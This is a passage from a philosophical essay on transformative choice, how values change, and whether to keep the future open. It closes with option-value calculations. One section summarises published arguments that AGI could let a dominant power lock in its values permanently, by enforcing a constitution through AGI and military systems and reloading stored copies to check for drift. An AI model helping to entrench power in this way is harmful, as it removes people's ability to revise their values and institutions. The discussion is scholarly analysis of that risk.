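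Pettigrew accepts that something both selves value equally could fix the size of a common unit, but it would not fix the zero point. Aneri's taste in ice cream, for example, would presumably survive police training, so the gap between how much she values chocolate and vanilla might serve as the unit. An error in the later self's zero point would affect all the options equally if they led to the same later self, but here they lead to different ones. If the emigrant's later self should have been 3 points higher on the common scale, she would value the changed life at 12 rather than 9, and the threshold would fall from 0.6 to 0.375.

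Pettigrew proposes comparing a change in values over time with a difference that the person already recognizes. The emigrant might judge that she values life abroad with work in her old profession more than she used to, and that the increase is as large as her earlier preference for that life over life abroad without such work. If she can make two suitable judgments of this kind about different outcomes, they fix both the unit and the zero point. She only has to judge whether two differences are the same size, not how intense any of her desires is in absolute terms.

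This is fairly easy for someone who has already changed and remembers her earlier preferences well, but much harder for someone still deciding, because she has to predict her later self's judgments. Even after the change, her new values may affect how she remembers the old ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Paul has questioned whether people can meaningfully compare their selves in this way, partly because of research on how people with disabilities judge their own well-being. The entry leaves open whether any such method can succeed. A rough comparison is enough when one option is far better, but not when the woman's later weight is close to 0.6.

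### How much a future self should count

Even with a perfect scale, the woman needs a reason to give her later self a weight of 0.7 rather than 0.5. Pettigrew offers considerations for setting the weights but does not claim that rationality requires exact figures. A past self may deserve some weight because the present self benefits from her efforts. For future selves, he relies on Derek Parfit's idea of connectedness, the extent to which two selves share memories, beliefs and other mental states. A person usually shares fewer of these with her self forty years from now than with her self next week, so she may give the more distant self less weight.

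Pettigrew argues that shared values matter too, and draws on the rest of Parfit's story about the young Russian socialist. The Russian signs a document giving his future estates to the peasants and makes his wife promise never to cancel it, even if he later asks her to. Normally a person can release others from promises made to him, but Parfit thinks the wife should refuse her middle-aged husband. He has lost the ideals of the young man she made the promise to, and so cannot release her on that man's behalf. Pettigrew concludes that a person may give less weight to a later self the further that self's values are from her own.

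If the weights ignored this distance, a person could score well on the formula by acquiring values that are easy to satisfy. Someone living under an oppressive government, for example, might come to accept it instead of resisting. Similarly, a drug might make the emigrant value her new life at 24 instead of 9. With a weight of 0.6 for her later self, leaving would score 16. But if the drug changed her so much that her later self deserved a weight of only 0.1, leaving would score 6, and she should stay.

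But if distance reduces a later self's weight, the formula also favors whatever values a person happens to have. By this reasoning, a cruel man considering an experience that would make him kind should discount the kind man he might become, and should discount him more if the reform would be more complete. Pettigrew describes a milder case in which Giang takes everything seriously but wishes he were a little more frivolous. The frivolous Giang would be further from him in values, though closer to what he wants to be. Giang could count this wish among his current values, which would give it some influence without the veto that Pettigrew rejects. The cruel man has no such wish, and Pettigrew's formula gives him no separate reason to reform.

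Paul has a more basic objection. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, she argued in 2022 that Pettigrew treats a person's future selves as third parties. Combining their values is like combining the wishes of several citizens, whereas a person deciding about her own future wants to know how to live one life. Ordinary prudence seems to support Paul, since someone saving for retirement does not normally think of herself as giving money to an elderly relative.

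Pettigrew's book came out before this criticism, but it contains the beginnings of a reply. He accepts the comparison with a group because a person's selves can disagree as sharply as different people do, but the weight he gives each self can reflect how closely it is connected to the person deciding. This answers the complaint that his method ignores the special relationship between a person and her future selves, but not the complaint that she should experience the later values as her own. However, a method that required this would be useless for the changes Paul considers most difficult, because Paul thinks a person cannot take up the later point of view in advance.

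R. A. Briggs has proposed a different way of being fair to one's selves, which the encyclopedia describes as an appeal to prudence. Briggs gives a person's actual preferences priority over those she would have had in other circumstances, but does not give her present preferences priority over her future ones. This works well when the future preferences do not depend on her choice. A young worker who will certainly want a comfortable old age should respect that preference now, whatever she thinks of it. But the preferences of the emigrant's changed self become actual only if she leaves, so she cannot find out which preferences are actual before she decides. She would also need some way to compare the strength of her present preferences with that of the preferences she would have abroad, since the two would still conflict.

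The objection about strangers is weaker when the chooser is a society, since most of those affected really are other people. But Pettigrew's reasons for unequal weights are harder to defend here. While it may be fair for a woman to discount a later self who does not share her ideals, it would be unfair for a parliament to discount later generations because they would disagree with it, even if it called them its own future selves.

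### Values that are missing from the list

All these calculations assume that the chooser can list the values she might come to hold. Pettigrew's method needs an especially complete list because its result can depend on how finely she divides the outcomes. Someone who treats being a parent as one outcome may get a different answer from someone who distinguishes raising an introvert from raising an extrovert. Pettigrew proposes describing the outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any past, present or possible future self cares about. The twelfth-century abbot in the earlier example could not have included everything his successors would care about.

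Decision theorists and economists were studying such gaps long before Paul wrote about them. Their subject is awareness growth, which Villiger describes as an expansion of the outcomes a person considers possible. One proposal, reverse Bayesianism, concerns how to adjust probabilities after discovering a new possibility. Suppose someone thought one outcome twice as likely as another, and then learns of a third and gives it a probability of 0.1. She divides the remaining 0.9 between the first two in the old proportion, giving them 0.6 and 0.3. The rule is reasonable if the discovery has no bearing on the old outcomes, but a person who learns of a new value may also have to reconsider the familiar ones. In either case, the rule gives no guidance on how to choose before the discovery.

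Steele and Stefánsson's extra column, headed with question marks, is meant for that earlier stage. The emigrant could add a possible life in which she comes to hold values she cannot now describe. Suppose her later self again has a weight of 0.8, so that leaving scores 8 if her values change as expected and staying scores 7. She thinks there is a 20 percent chance that leaving would instead give her values missing from her list. Call the score in that case *x*. Leaving then has a value of 0.8 × 8 + 0.2*x*, which is more than 7 only if *x* is greater than 3. If the chance of unlisted values were 10 percent, *x* would only have to be greater than −2. She can therefore decide without knowing *x* exactly if she has some reason to think it is above or below the threshold.

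The woman seems unable to calculate *x* itself. Under Pettigrew's method, *x* depends on how much an unknown self would value her life and on how much weight that self should have. The weight depends partly on how close that self's values would be to her present ones, which she cannot measure because she cannot describe the new values. She would have to follow Steele and Stefánsson's advice and rely on her experience of similar decisions.

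Staying at home may also give her values she did not foresee. If that is just as likely as it is abroad, and the score in that case would be the same *x*, this adds the same amount to both options. Leaving is then still better, as it was before she added the extra column. Unforeseen values affect the decision only if one option is more likely to produce them, or if the ones it produces are likely to be better or worse than the other's. People who worry about unknown consequences often consider only those of the less familiar option.

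Emigrants can often judge these differences, but for a society planning for several centuries, most of the probability may belong in the column with the question marks, under every option. Two careful planners could then use the same formula and the same history and still reach opposite conclusions because they guessed differently about *x*. Option value, the extra worth of leaving later choices available, might still favor some options over others, since it does not require the planners to agree on which values their successors will hold.

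## The view that new values can be learned or made by commitment

Paul and Pettigrew both write about a person who decides after comparing her present values with the ones she would acquire. Agnes Callard thinks people usually acquire values instead by working at it for months or years. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, a chapter of her book *Aspiration*, Callard (2018) describes this work as a kind of learning that the learner directs herself. In Ruth Chang's rival account, a person can change who she is by committing herself to an option. On either account, a person can change her values rationally without first showing that the new life would be better.

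### Working toward a value one only partly grasps

Callard's main example is a student who wants to appreciate classical music. Her interest may begin by accident, when a performance moves her more than she expected. She senses there is more in the music than she can hear, so she takes a class. At first she often finds the music dull and has to rely on other motives. She works for her teacher's approval, arranges to meet a friend at the symphony so she won't go to a movie instead, and pinches herself to stay awake. She gets through an opera by promising herself a chocolate bar at the end.

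With practice she needs these aids less. She still cannot give the music her full attention, because she keeps checking whether she is listening properly, but eventually she stops checking and just listens. She hears how two performances of a piece differ, buys season tickets and is disappointed when she has to miss a concert. Looking back, she can say that this was what she wanted all along, although she could not have described it when she started.

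Callard calls the student's reason for taking the class a proleptic reason, a reason to pursue a value one so far grasps only dimly. The student can already state part of it, such as wanting her teacher's approval, but she will fully understand the rest only once she loves music. The chocolate cannot be her whole reason, since she could eat it at home. She also cannot claim to act from a love of music she does not yet have. According to *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), an earlier chapter, she knows her appreciation is defective and feels a need to improve it.

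A person can have a vague goal without aspiring. Someone who wants an entertaining evening but has not decided how to spend it already knows why she should finish her work first. A patient who doesn't understand her disease knows that she wants a cure, and can leave the medical knowledge to her doctor. The music student has to learn to appreciate music herself, and she cannot be sure she wants that appreciation until she has it.

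Aspiration differs from the small, reversible steps that Ullmann-Margalit recommends, though the two may look alike, because the student interprets the results differently. Someone who gets bored while trying out life abroad takes it as evidence against the place, while the student who gets bored at the opera takes it as evidence that she has not yet learned to listen. This makes it hard to know when to quit, because she can blame herself for every dull evening. Callard accepts that aspirants cannot judge their own progress with confidence and must rely on others' judgment. A good teacher will tell a student when she is wasting her time, but a bad one may want her to keep paying for lessons.

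Callard thinks that even becoming a parent is usually a long approach of this sort. As Thomason describes her view in *Aspiration*, a review of her book, people fantasize about parenthood, read about it and spend time with children while wondering what having their own would be like, rather than becoming parents in one sudden step. A couple's decision to go ahead is one episode in a longer change, which may include false starts. The Philosophers' Magazine's review, also titled *Aspiration*, notes that Callard argues against the assumption that a person simply decides to be changed and the transformation then runs its course.

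This describes many planned pregnancies well, and it makes Paul's second problem less severe. Such a couple already has some of the values of parents when their child is born, so they are not choosing entirely from the standpoint of people who lack them. They still take a risk, because they may find that they misjudged parenthood and, unlike the music student who can drop her class, they cannot undo the birth. Callard's account is also not an argument for having children. Another of her examples is a couple who cannot have them and who struggle past their sadness until they come to value the freedom of a life without children.

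### How a self can create its successor

Callard's view has to answer a puzzle that she adapts from Galen Strawson's argument against moral responsibility. If someone's new values follow from her old ones, she has not created anything new. For example, a woman who joins a gym so that she will come to like exercise, because she wants to be healthy, is only acting on what she already valued. If her new values do not follow from her old ones, they seem to come from luck or outside influence rather than from her. Either way, it seems that nobody can create her own values.

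Approving of a new value does not solve the problem, because a person has to judge it by the values she has, and concluding that she ought to care about music does not make her care about it. Callard also considers Joseph Raz's view that people create reasons for their later selves by taking up goals, much as they create duties by making promises. She asks why the earlier self made the promise. If the earlier self acted on values she already had, we need to know where those came from, and if she acted for no reason, her new values are arbitrary.

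Callard thinks these accounts go wrong by giving authority to the earlier self. In her view, the student looks up to the music lover she will become and tries to meet standards she does not yet fully understand, rather than setting rules for her later self. The two selves are connected because the later one provides the standard for judging the earlier one's efforts. But the love of music is still new, because the student did not derive it from anything she valued before.

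Callard argues that the causes of this change are ordinary ones, such as the student's desires and her teacher's encouragement, and that they come before their effects. The later self provides only the standard for judging the earlier steps, so the account does not imply that the future causes the past. We judge a rough draft in a similar way, by whether it was on the way to a good poem, without thinking that the finished poem caused the draft.

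The reply deals with causation, but it leaves open which later self has the authority. With a different teacher, the student might have come to love jazz and find opera absurd. Either later self could see her early efforts as steps in the right direction. Relying on later gladness raises the same problem, as the previous section described, since a person could be glad of either of two incompatible choices. The student needs a reason to look up to one possible later self rather than another, and the mere fact that a self comes later does not give her one.

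### Making a reason by committing

Chang (2015), in *Transformative Choices*, distinguishes between being changed by something that follows from a choice and changing oneself by making the choice. One of her examples is Mike May, who partly regained his sight in 1999 after 43 years of blindness. If learning to see changed him, standard theories of choice can deal with his case, for instance with the rule that he should act on his present preferences after considering how they might change. Chang thinks those theories fail only when a person changes herself by choosing, because they assume that choosing something cannot create a reason to choose it.

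That assumption is well motivated. If choosing could create reasons without limit, a mother could make it right to buy her child endless toys just by deciding to, even if they were bad for the child. Chang avoids this by distinguishing given reasons, which do not depend on a person's will, from reasons that a person creates by committing herself. Given reasons come first, so if they favor one option, a commitment cannot change what the person should do.

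Chang thinks the given reasons can fail to settle a choice when two options are on a par, which means that they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good. Suppose a woman thinks that having a child would be neither better nor worse for her than remaining childless. Chang thinks a small improvement to one option, such as a part-time nanny, often would not make it the better one, as it would if the two were exactly equal. It would also be odd to choose by flipping a coin, as one might between two equally good options.

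The woman can then commit to something distinctive about one option, such as the bond between parent and child. On Chang's view, this gives her a new reason to become a parent, which may make having a child the option she has most reason to choose. She has changed from someone for whom the two lives were on a par into someone for whom they are not. She could instead have a child because all her friends are having them, which Chang calls drifting, or pick an option arbitrarily. What followed might still transform her, but the change would not be her own doing.

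Chang's account has difficulty with the kind of ignorance that Paul describes. A woman who had no idea which life was better would still have no idea after someone offered her a nanny, so her continued uncertainty does not show that the options are on a par. If one of them is in fact better, her given reasons have not run out, and her commitment cannot create the reason she thinks it does. Chang believes that people can usually give new experiences a rough value, which makes this less of a problem for parenthood. The problem is serious when the chooser cannot evaluate the change at all, because she then cannot tell whether she is in a position to commit.

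Chang also uses "transformation" very broadly. She thinks a person's character, in the relevant sense, consists of the reasons that person has created through commitment, so someone who commits herself to a beach holiday over an equally eligible one in the mountains becomes, to that small extent, a beach person. But most people who say parenthood changed them mean that they came to love their child and to care less about other things. A commitment can give a woman a reason to do what a loving parent does, and it may help her through the first bad months, but it does not guarantee that she will feel the love. That feeling is closer to what Callard is trying to explain.

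### Asking what one's identity requires

*Choosing to be changed* proposes that a person can also decide by consulting her practical identity, meaning the values, roles and commitments she already endorses as her own. Julia, the English doctor considering work in Syria, cannot predict what the work will be like, but she knows that she values being a doctor and helping people in need, and this gives her a reason to go. Similarly, someone who values friendship will miss a football match to comfort a friend whose mother has died, without comparing how the two evenings would feel.

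McQueen also applies this to parenthood. Someone who loves caring for others and spending time with family has reasons to have a child, while someone who values solitude, travel and long working days has reasons not to. McQueen intends the proposal to add to Paul's appeal to revelation, not replace it, since someone might still choose to become a soldier only to find out what battle is like.

An obvious objection is that the experience may change the identity that the person consulted. McQueen asks why this should matter to someone who wants her actions to express what she values now, if she can neither predict nor control how she will change. This is a reasonable answer for Julia, but it does not help Ullmann-Margalit's boring father, who predicted his change fairly accurately. If he had followed his practical identity, he would have remained childless, and the proposal gives him no way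 to take account of how content he would later be.

The proposal also works better for people who are satisfied with who they are. A son who has grown up expecting to run the family farm may sincerely endorse that role but have an inkling that a different life would suit him better. If he asks only what his identity commits him to, he will stay. If he treats the inkling as part of his identity, he is already doing something like aspiring. Consulting one's identity is most useful when the new life would serve old values, as with Julia, and least useful when those values are in doubt.

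### Whether there has to be a value to learn

Callard describes aspiration as learning, which suggests there is something for the student to learn. A moral realist, or someone who holds a similar view about the value of art, can take this literally and say that the music was valuable before the student could appreciate it, and that she was missing something.

The realist also has a simple way to distinguish good aspirations from bad ones. A recruit to a violent movement may at first find its cruelty hard to bear. He has an inkling of some great purpose, admires an older member, and works to overcome his reluctance until he takes pride in what he does. His progress looks much like the music student's, and he later approves of it. The realist can say that the student learned to see a real value, while the recruit came to believe in one that does not exist. Callard allows for such failures in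 saying that aspirants may give up known goods for something that "may or may not be good".

Callard discusses a related suggestion that the value of music itself guides the student, so the explanation does not need to mention her future self. She replies that pinching oneself at a concert is not normally a way of appreciating music. It makes sense as a response to the music's value only because the student is trying to become someone who listens without doing so. This shows why we need to mention the later listener to understand what the student is doing, but not that becoming that listener is worthwhile. The recruit's case suggests that we need other grounds for deciding whether it is.

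Anti-realists cannot appeal to such an independent value, but they can still make sense of aspiration. They can say that the student is trying to discover her own idealised values, which here means what she would care about after practicing, listening to good performances and hearing from experienced listeners. Her inkling is a guess about what she would then care about, based on the little she has enjoyed so far. The guess can be wrong, since she might study for years with excellent teachers and still be bored. She can therefore learn something, or fail to, even if music has no value apart from people's responses to it.

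Callard does not offer this reading, but it fits her claim that the standard comes from the later self. It also lets the anti-realist ask whether the recruit would have accepted his training if he had known how it worked, for example that the movement would cut him off from his friends and punish him for doubting. If not, his new values are not what he would value after a process he could accept. If he would have, the anti-realist can condemn him by her own values but cannot say that he failed to learn something, which realists will think gives up too much.

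The anti-realist reading also makes it less clear whether someone learns a value or makes it. If equally good teachers would lead the student to opera or to jazz, there may be no fact about which kind of music she really values. She discovers what she can come to love, but she partly makes herself an opera lover by choosing the class. Chang's account could apply here, because the student might commit herself to opera when neither option is better.

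The commitment view depends less on metaethics. Chang mostly writes about given reasons as if they came from facts about what is good, but says that she could make the same points in terms of preferences. An anti-realist could therefore treat a woman's existing preferences as her given reasons, and say that she can commit herself when they do not settle the matter. Anti-realists would lose part of Chang's protection against creating reasons at will, because a cruel man's given reasons would include his preference for cruelty. Realists can accept commitments too. Kirwin says in *Value Realism and Idiosyncrasy* that a hybrid form of realism is widely held, in which some value comes from a person's own attitudes.

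Sometimes people change their minds about a value without having learned it or made it. Klenk and van de Poel (2023), in *Not a Good Fix*, distinguish a change in people's convictions about value from a change in the value itself. Their example is the Junkers G.38, which carried up to 34 passengers and was an excellent aircraft by the standards of the 1930s. It would be a bad passenger aircraft today because it was so loud and carried so few people, but experts now do not think that the experts of the 1930s were mistaken. People can sometimes reject the convictions of an earlier time without saying that either side was wrong. Something similar may be true of privacy, which may matter more now that computers can infer so much about people.

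### Values without an inkling, and societies

Nobody can aspire to a value she has no inkling of, because she would have nothing to work toward. Callard's answer to the puzzle of self-creation depends on a middle ground between fully grasping a value and not grasping it at all. But inklings can come by chance, and a person can make them more likely. In one of Callard's examples, someone who happens to live in Osaka may become curious about food there and later develop a passion for it. A person might also move to a new city or read widely in the hope of finding something to care about, without knowing what it will be.

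The twelfth-century abbot discussed earlier knew that priests must keep confessions secret. In that sense he had an inkling of privacy, and he might have come to think that people have a claim to keep other things secret too. But he could not have aspired to protect personal data, and he had no teacher who already cared about it. He could not have committed to it either, because on Chang's account a person commits to some feature of an option, and he could not have named the feature. At most he could have committed to listening to new moral claims as they arose, which is a way of forming values and not the values themselves.

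Societies sometimes seem to aspire. In 1776 the American Declaration of Independence stated that all men are created equal, although many of its signers held slaves. Later campaigners against slavery and for women's rights appealed to those words, and many people now judge that the signers failed to live up to their own standard. In a similar way, a student's later understanding can show what was missing from her first efforts. But the signers may not have had even an inkling of what later readers found in the sentence. Some of them may have meant only men like themselves, in which case later generations made a new value and used the old words to express it.

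A society also differs from the student in who does the work and who benefits. She sits through the dull concerts and later enjoys the good ones herself, whereas most people who begin a long social change will not live to see it completed. She also chose her class and can leave it, but citizens who have an inkling of a new value may use schools or laws to teach the rest, who never asked to learn. If the people they taught eventually approved, that would be weak evidence that the teaching was right, for the same reason that approval after a nudge is. And while a music student can learn from people who already love music, a society trying to develop a new value has no such teachers unless a minority or another society already has it.

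Much social change involves neither aspiration nor commitment. Klenk and van de Poel cite other writers who have linked changing values to technology, including the effect of contraceptives on sexual morality and of new weapons on dueling among aristocrats. A population's convictions can also shift because older people die and younger people disagree with them. This can happen without anyone learning or deciding anything, so it is closer to what Chang calls drifting.

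A society can commit itself more easily than it can aspire, because it has procedures for making decisions. A town that can afford either a concert hall or a sports ground, and finds them on a par, might choose the hall and set out to become a musical town. But the interests of everyone affected, including people not yet born, are among the given reasons, and the town council cannot override them by an act of will. Chang's theory is also about reasons that a person creates for herself. The councillors' grandchildren will inherit the hall, and knocking it down may be wasteful, but they have not committed themselves to music. Similarly, if the founders of a state tried to fix its values permanently, their successors might have good reasons to keep those values, but the founders' commitment alone would not be one of them.

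## The case that not knowing future values favours keeping the future open

Founders who fix a state's values permanently may be making a mistake by their own standards, whatever they owe their successors. The argument for this does not depend on moral truths:

1. If people go on learning and reflecting, their values may change in ways they cannot assess in advance.
2. Fixing today's values would be irreversible.
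3. Many people want their values to go on developing.
4. Fixing today's values would therefore frustrate something many people now want, and would permanently rule out ways of life they might later have preferred.
5. So fixing today's values can be a mistake by the standards of people alive today, even if there are no moral truths.

The argument shows only that fixing values can be a mistake. Someone who wants her values to stay as they are can accept the first two steps and still fix her values. Someone else may want her values to develop but think waiting is too dangerous.

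### Wanting to grow

A woman of thirty may hope to be wiser at sixty, and may think wisdom involves more than knowing more facts. She expects to care more about some things and less about others, though she cannot say which. Her hope is a meta-preference, a preference about her own values, and it is as much a part of her present values as her love of her work. If someone offered to prevent all her other values from ever changing, this hope would give her a reason to refuse.

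The woman wants the values she would reach by learning more, living through things and listening to people who disagree with her. Her wish differs slightly from the wish for revelation that Paul describes, because she would turn down a pill that made her care only about collecting stamps, however much she discovered by taking it. Kauppinen objected that discovery has too little value to settle whether to have a child. His objection has less force here, because the woman expects to live by her later values for decades and is not merely curious about them.

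A critic could ask why she expects those values to be better. If she is an anti-realist, she cannot answer that they will be closer to the truth. She might say that at fifteen she cared far too much about what her classmates thought, and that she is glad she no longer does. Being glad afterwards is weak evidence by itself, but she can also approve of how the change happened. She moved to another town, made friends with people unlike her and had time to think. She would not approve of how she had changed if she had picked up her opinions from a bully she feared. She can want more changes like the one she approves of without believing in moral truths.

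Her wish supports leaving values open to reflection, but gives no reason to welcome changes that come from fear, advertising or forgetting. It also does not have to cover every value. Most people who would like their priorities to mature do not want their grandchildren to accept slavery, and they could consistently try to settle that question permanently while leaving others open.

Parfit's young Russian would reject the third step, at least for his socialism. An open society lets him keep his ideals, whereas a society that fixed everyone's values would give the woman no chance to develop hers. That is some reason to prefer openness when people disagree about it. But he also wants the peasants to keep his land, and later voters in an open society might not let them. For a whole society, the strength of the argument depends partly on how many people are like him and how much they would lose.

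### Values people may already have

One reason for a person to care now about values she does not seem to have is that she may already have them. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom (2003) defends transhumanism, a movement that wants people to be free to use technology to extend their lives and abilities. He argues that just as chimpanzees cannot understand human ambitions, philosophy or friendships, beings with much greater abilities than ours might have ways of living and feeling that we cannot appreciate.

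Bostrom argues that such ways of living could be valuable by our own standards, relying on David Lewis's theory of value. In *Dispositional theories of value* (2009, first published in 1989), Lewis proposes that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. Bostrom explains this to mean that something is a value for a person if she would want to want it after becoming perfectly acquainted with it and thinking about it as clearly as possible. She may not want it now, or even want to want it, because she has never encountered it.

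On this theory, opera was already a value for Callard's music student while it still bored her, if she would have wanted to love it once she knew it well. A school that dropped music because no pupil asked for it would then have denied her something she already valued in this sense. Similarly, a society that made its members' current wants permanent might exclude things that they already value in Lewis's sense. Bostrom concludes that exploring new values does not require people to abandon their current ones. He repeats the argument in *Human Genetic Enhancements*, where he imagines a love stronger and more secure than anyone has yet felt.

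Lewis's theory gives an anti-realist one way to define idealised values, but it leaves much open. Which conditions are ideal and who "we" are are among the questions Lewis himself lists. If people's dispositions differ, a new way of life may be a value for some and not for others.

The theory also has difficulty with transformative experiences, because it is unclear whether a person's later approval reveals a disposition she had before or one that the experience gave her. Lewis's condition that she would want to want the thing helps in simple cases such as heroin, since someone who knew the drug well might want it badly and still wish she did not. It helps less with the vampire's bite, which might also change what a person wants to want.

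Bostrom's argument shows only that such values may exist, but that is enough to justify keeping options open if doing so requires little sacrifice. He favours careful, gradual exploration over leaping into the unknown, and thinks it may be indispensable for learning what people would be willing to give up. He also says individuals should be free to remain as they are. His first priority is avoiding extinction and other disasters that would permanently destroy humanity's potential.

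### Situations nobody has faced

Nora Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, gives a different reason to expect new values. Because human minds are limited, nobody starts life knowing every situation she might encounter, and people sometimes face one they have no view on. They then have to form a view, which Ammann counts as a change in values. Technology often produces such situations, as contraceptives did for sexual morality and artificial wombs might do for parenthood.

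A new value can refine an old one rather than replace it. Ammann's example is Clara, who at first thinks honesty means not knowingly saying false things. Later she decides that it also rules out misleading people with true statements. Ammann considers this a real change because Clara could have refined her idea of honesty differently, for example by deciding which white lies are acceptable.

Ammann rejects the objection that Clara's later view was in her all along and only needed time to appear. She gives the example of a child who hates violence, who might grow up to be a pacifist or might come to believe that only a strong state can keep the peace. The child's early feelings fit both outcomes, so they do not contain either one. Ammann adds that a person could have all her later values from the start only if her picture of the world already included everything she would ever come to care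 about, which Ammann thinks very unlikely for a limited mind.

Bostrom's argument is hard to reconcile with Ammann's, because he suggests that people may already have the values they will later discover, whereas she thinks they often create their values and could have created others. A defender of Lewis could say that a person may be disposed to value something she has no concept of, just as sugar is disposed to dissolve in liquids that nobody has invented yet. This answers Ammann's point about the child's picture of the world, but not her point about different paths. If Clara could have reached either view of honesty under equally good conditions, her dispositions do not determine which view is hers.

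The case for openness does not depend on whether Bostrom or Ammann is right. Fixing today's values might exclude some that people already have, as Bostrom's view implies. If Ammann is right, today's values have gaps, and later people would have to apply them to situations nobody had in mind. Suppose a society had permanently fixed its sexual morality before reliable contraception existed. It would still be applying rules based partly on the risk of pregnancy to people who no longer face that risk.

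Ammann's argument does not show that new values will be good, and the next part of her series is about telling legitimate changes from illegitimate ones. Her argument also does not show that fixed values cannot cope with new situations, since a regime could settle its basic principles and appoint judges to apply them to whatever came up.

### How a set of values could become permanent

Until now, judges have died and their successors have reinterpreted the principles. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do any intellectual work a human can, might change this. In *AGI and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve detailed values perfectly and to build institutions that pursue them for at least millions of years.

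William MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) summarizes how a dominant power might entrench its values. The power would write a constitution, train an AGI to enforce it, and make sure that all military and police systems obey it. It would store copies of the AGI in several places and reload the original from time to time to check later versions for drift. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American Constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court. The system could rule on new situations, but always from the point of view of the people who set it up.

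He also describes ways this could happen without a constitution. A ruler might live indefinitely. People might design their descendants, many of whom could be AI systems, to share their views. Individuals might alter their own minds so that no evidence could shake a particular belief. In several of these cases change would remain possible, but nobody with power would want it. The second step of the argument therefore does not require change to be physically impossible.

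MacAskill is not confident that any of this will happen, but thinks it likely enough to matter. The claims about millions of years are hard to assess because nobody has built an institution of this kind, and it might fail in ways its designers did not foresee. But even if it lasted a much shorter time, it could be irreversible for everyone alive when it began.

MacAskill's reasons for openness differ from the argument at the start of this section. His book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) contrasts narrow, unreflective values with values that are open to moral exploration. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes a passage in which he says we should push toward exploratory values if lock-in is coming either way. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he imagined that the Nazis had won the Second World War and that people now congratulated themselves on the moral progress that followed.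 He concluded that we are probably "very far away from the moral truth" and should not lock in present Western values.

An anti-realist cannot accept that conclusion as he states it, but she can still use his example. It shows how easily people approve of the values they grew up with, so she might ask which of her own convictions she holds only because of who happened to win. She may want to examine those before anyone makes them permanent. She would do this because she cares how she came to hold her values, and people who do not care about that could reasonably ignore this reason.

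### What it is worth to choose later

Economists have tried to measure how much people gain by being able to choose later. Tjalling Koopmans discussed the problem in 1964. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considers a person who first picks a set of options and later picks one option from it. Someone booking a restaurant for next month might prefer a place that serves both fish and meat to one that serves only fish or only meat. If she knew what she would want next month, one of the specialized restaurants would be just as good. Kreps proved that, under certain conditions, people with such preferences choose as if they were uncertain about their future tastes.

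A simple version of this idea gives a menu *A* the value:

V(A) = Σₛ p(s) × max uₛ(x), choosing *x* from *A*

Here *s* is one set of tastes the person might later have, p(s) is its probability, and uₛ(x) is how much she would value option *x* if she had those tastes. For each set of tastes, she takes the value of the best option on the menu, then averages these values, weighting each by its probability.

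Suppose a society can permanently lock in way of life X or way of life Y, or leave both available. It thinks there is a 0.6 chance that later people will value X at 10 and Y at 2, and a 0.4 chance that they will value X at 1 and Y at 9.

| Decision now | Value if later people prefer X (probability 0.6) | Value if later people prefer Y (probability 0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix X | 10 | 1 | 6.4 |
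| Fix Y | 2 | 9 | 4.8 |
| Leave both open | 10 | 9 | 9.6 |

If the society has to fix one of them, it should fix X. Leaving both open is worth 3.2 more than fixing X, because later people can choose X in the first case and Y in the second. The society should therefore accept losses of up to 3.2 from delay, such as years of quarreling or going without the benefits of X in the meantime.

The whole advantage comes from the second case, in which fixing X would leave people with a life they value at 1 when they could have had one they value at 9. If the society were 95 percent sure that later people would prefer X, leaving both open would be worth only 0.4 more than fixing X. At even odds it would be worth 4 more, the most possible with these values. So the case for openness here is strengthened only by ignorance about which option people will prefer. If X were better under both sets of tastes,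 uncertainty about how much better would not matter.

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, writing about the development of wild land, showed in 1974 that irreversibility can matter in a similar way even if tastes stay the same. In an invented example, a dam would be worth 7, and the untouched valley will turn out to be worth either 12 or 0, with equal probability. The valley's expected value is 6, so a planner who compares only the averages will build the dam. If she waits until she knows what the valley is worth, she can keep it if it is worth 12 and build if it is worth 0, which gives an expected value of 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 7 = 9.5. She should wait unless the delay itself loses more than 2.5. This model suits a moral realist better because it fits the realist's view of new values as discoveries, while Kreps's suits an anti-realist better because it needs only a change in tastes.

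### Tastes that nobody has listed

The example assumes that the society can list the tastes later people might have. In *Static Choice in the Presence of Unforeseen Contingencies*, Kreps (1992) applied his approach to people who know that their list is incomplete. *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) quotes his suggestion that we can recognize such people by how much flexibility they want to keep. They are unwilling to commit in advance to a complete plan, even one that depends on every event they foresee.

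Dekel and colleagues explain that an unforeseen contingency differs from an event with zero probability. A firm that assigned zero probability to all unfamiliar events would see no risk in ignoring them, so those events would give it no reason to prefer a short contract to a long one. Yet one advantage of short contracts is that the near future is easier to foresee. Dekel and colleagues also point out that contracts often say who may decide instead of what to do, and that lawmakers deliberately leave constitutions vague so that people can adapt them.

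Leaving options open can help even with tastes that nobody has thought of. Whatever later people turn out to value, the best choice from a menu of X and Y will be at least as good for them as X alone. A society can know this without listing their tastes or assigning them probabilities. By contrast, Pettigrew's method requires the chooser to assign a score for a self they may be unable to describe. But the society must still know how much openness is worth to decide how much delay to accept.

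Kreps's work does not supply that figure. He starts from how much flexibility a person wants and works out what tastes would explain it, so using those tastes to prove that she should want the flexibility would be circular. Her choices do not reveal the probabilities either. Someone could give the first case a probability of 0.3 instead of 0.6, value X at 20 and Y at 4 in that case, and still make the same choices as the society in the example, as long as the second case was adjusted to match.

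Even the list of possible tastes can be uncertain. Dekel and colleagues describe a person who prefers longer menus to shorter ones, and show that several different lists would explain her behavior. *A Unique Subjective State Space for Unforeseen Contingencies* reports a later result that makes the list essentially unique if each possible future preference obeys expected utility theory. This helps describe people who want flexibility, but it doesn't establish how much flexibility a society ought to want. To estimate that, a society could ask how often people in the past came to value things that earlier generations had tried to rule out, though the estimate would be rough at best.

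### What the example takes for granted

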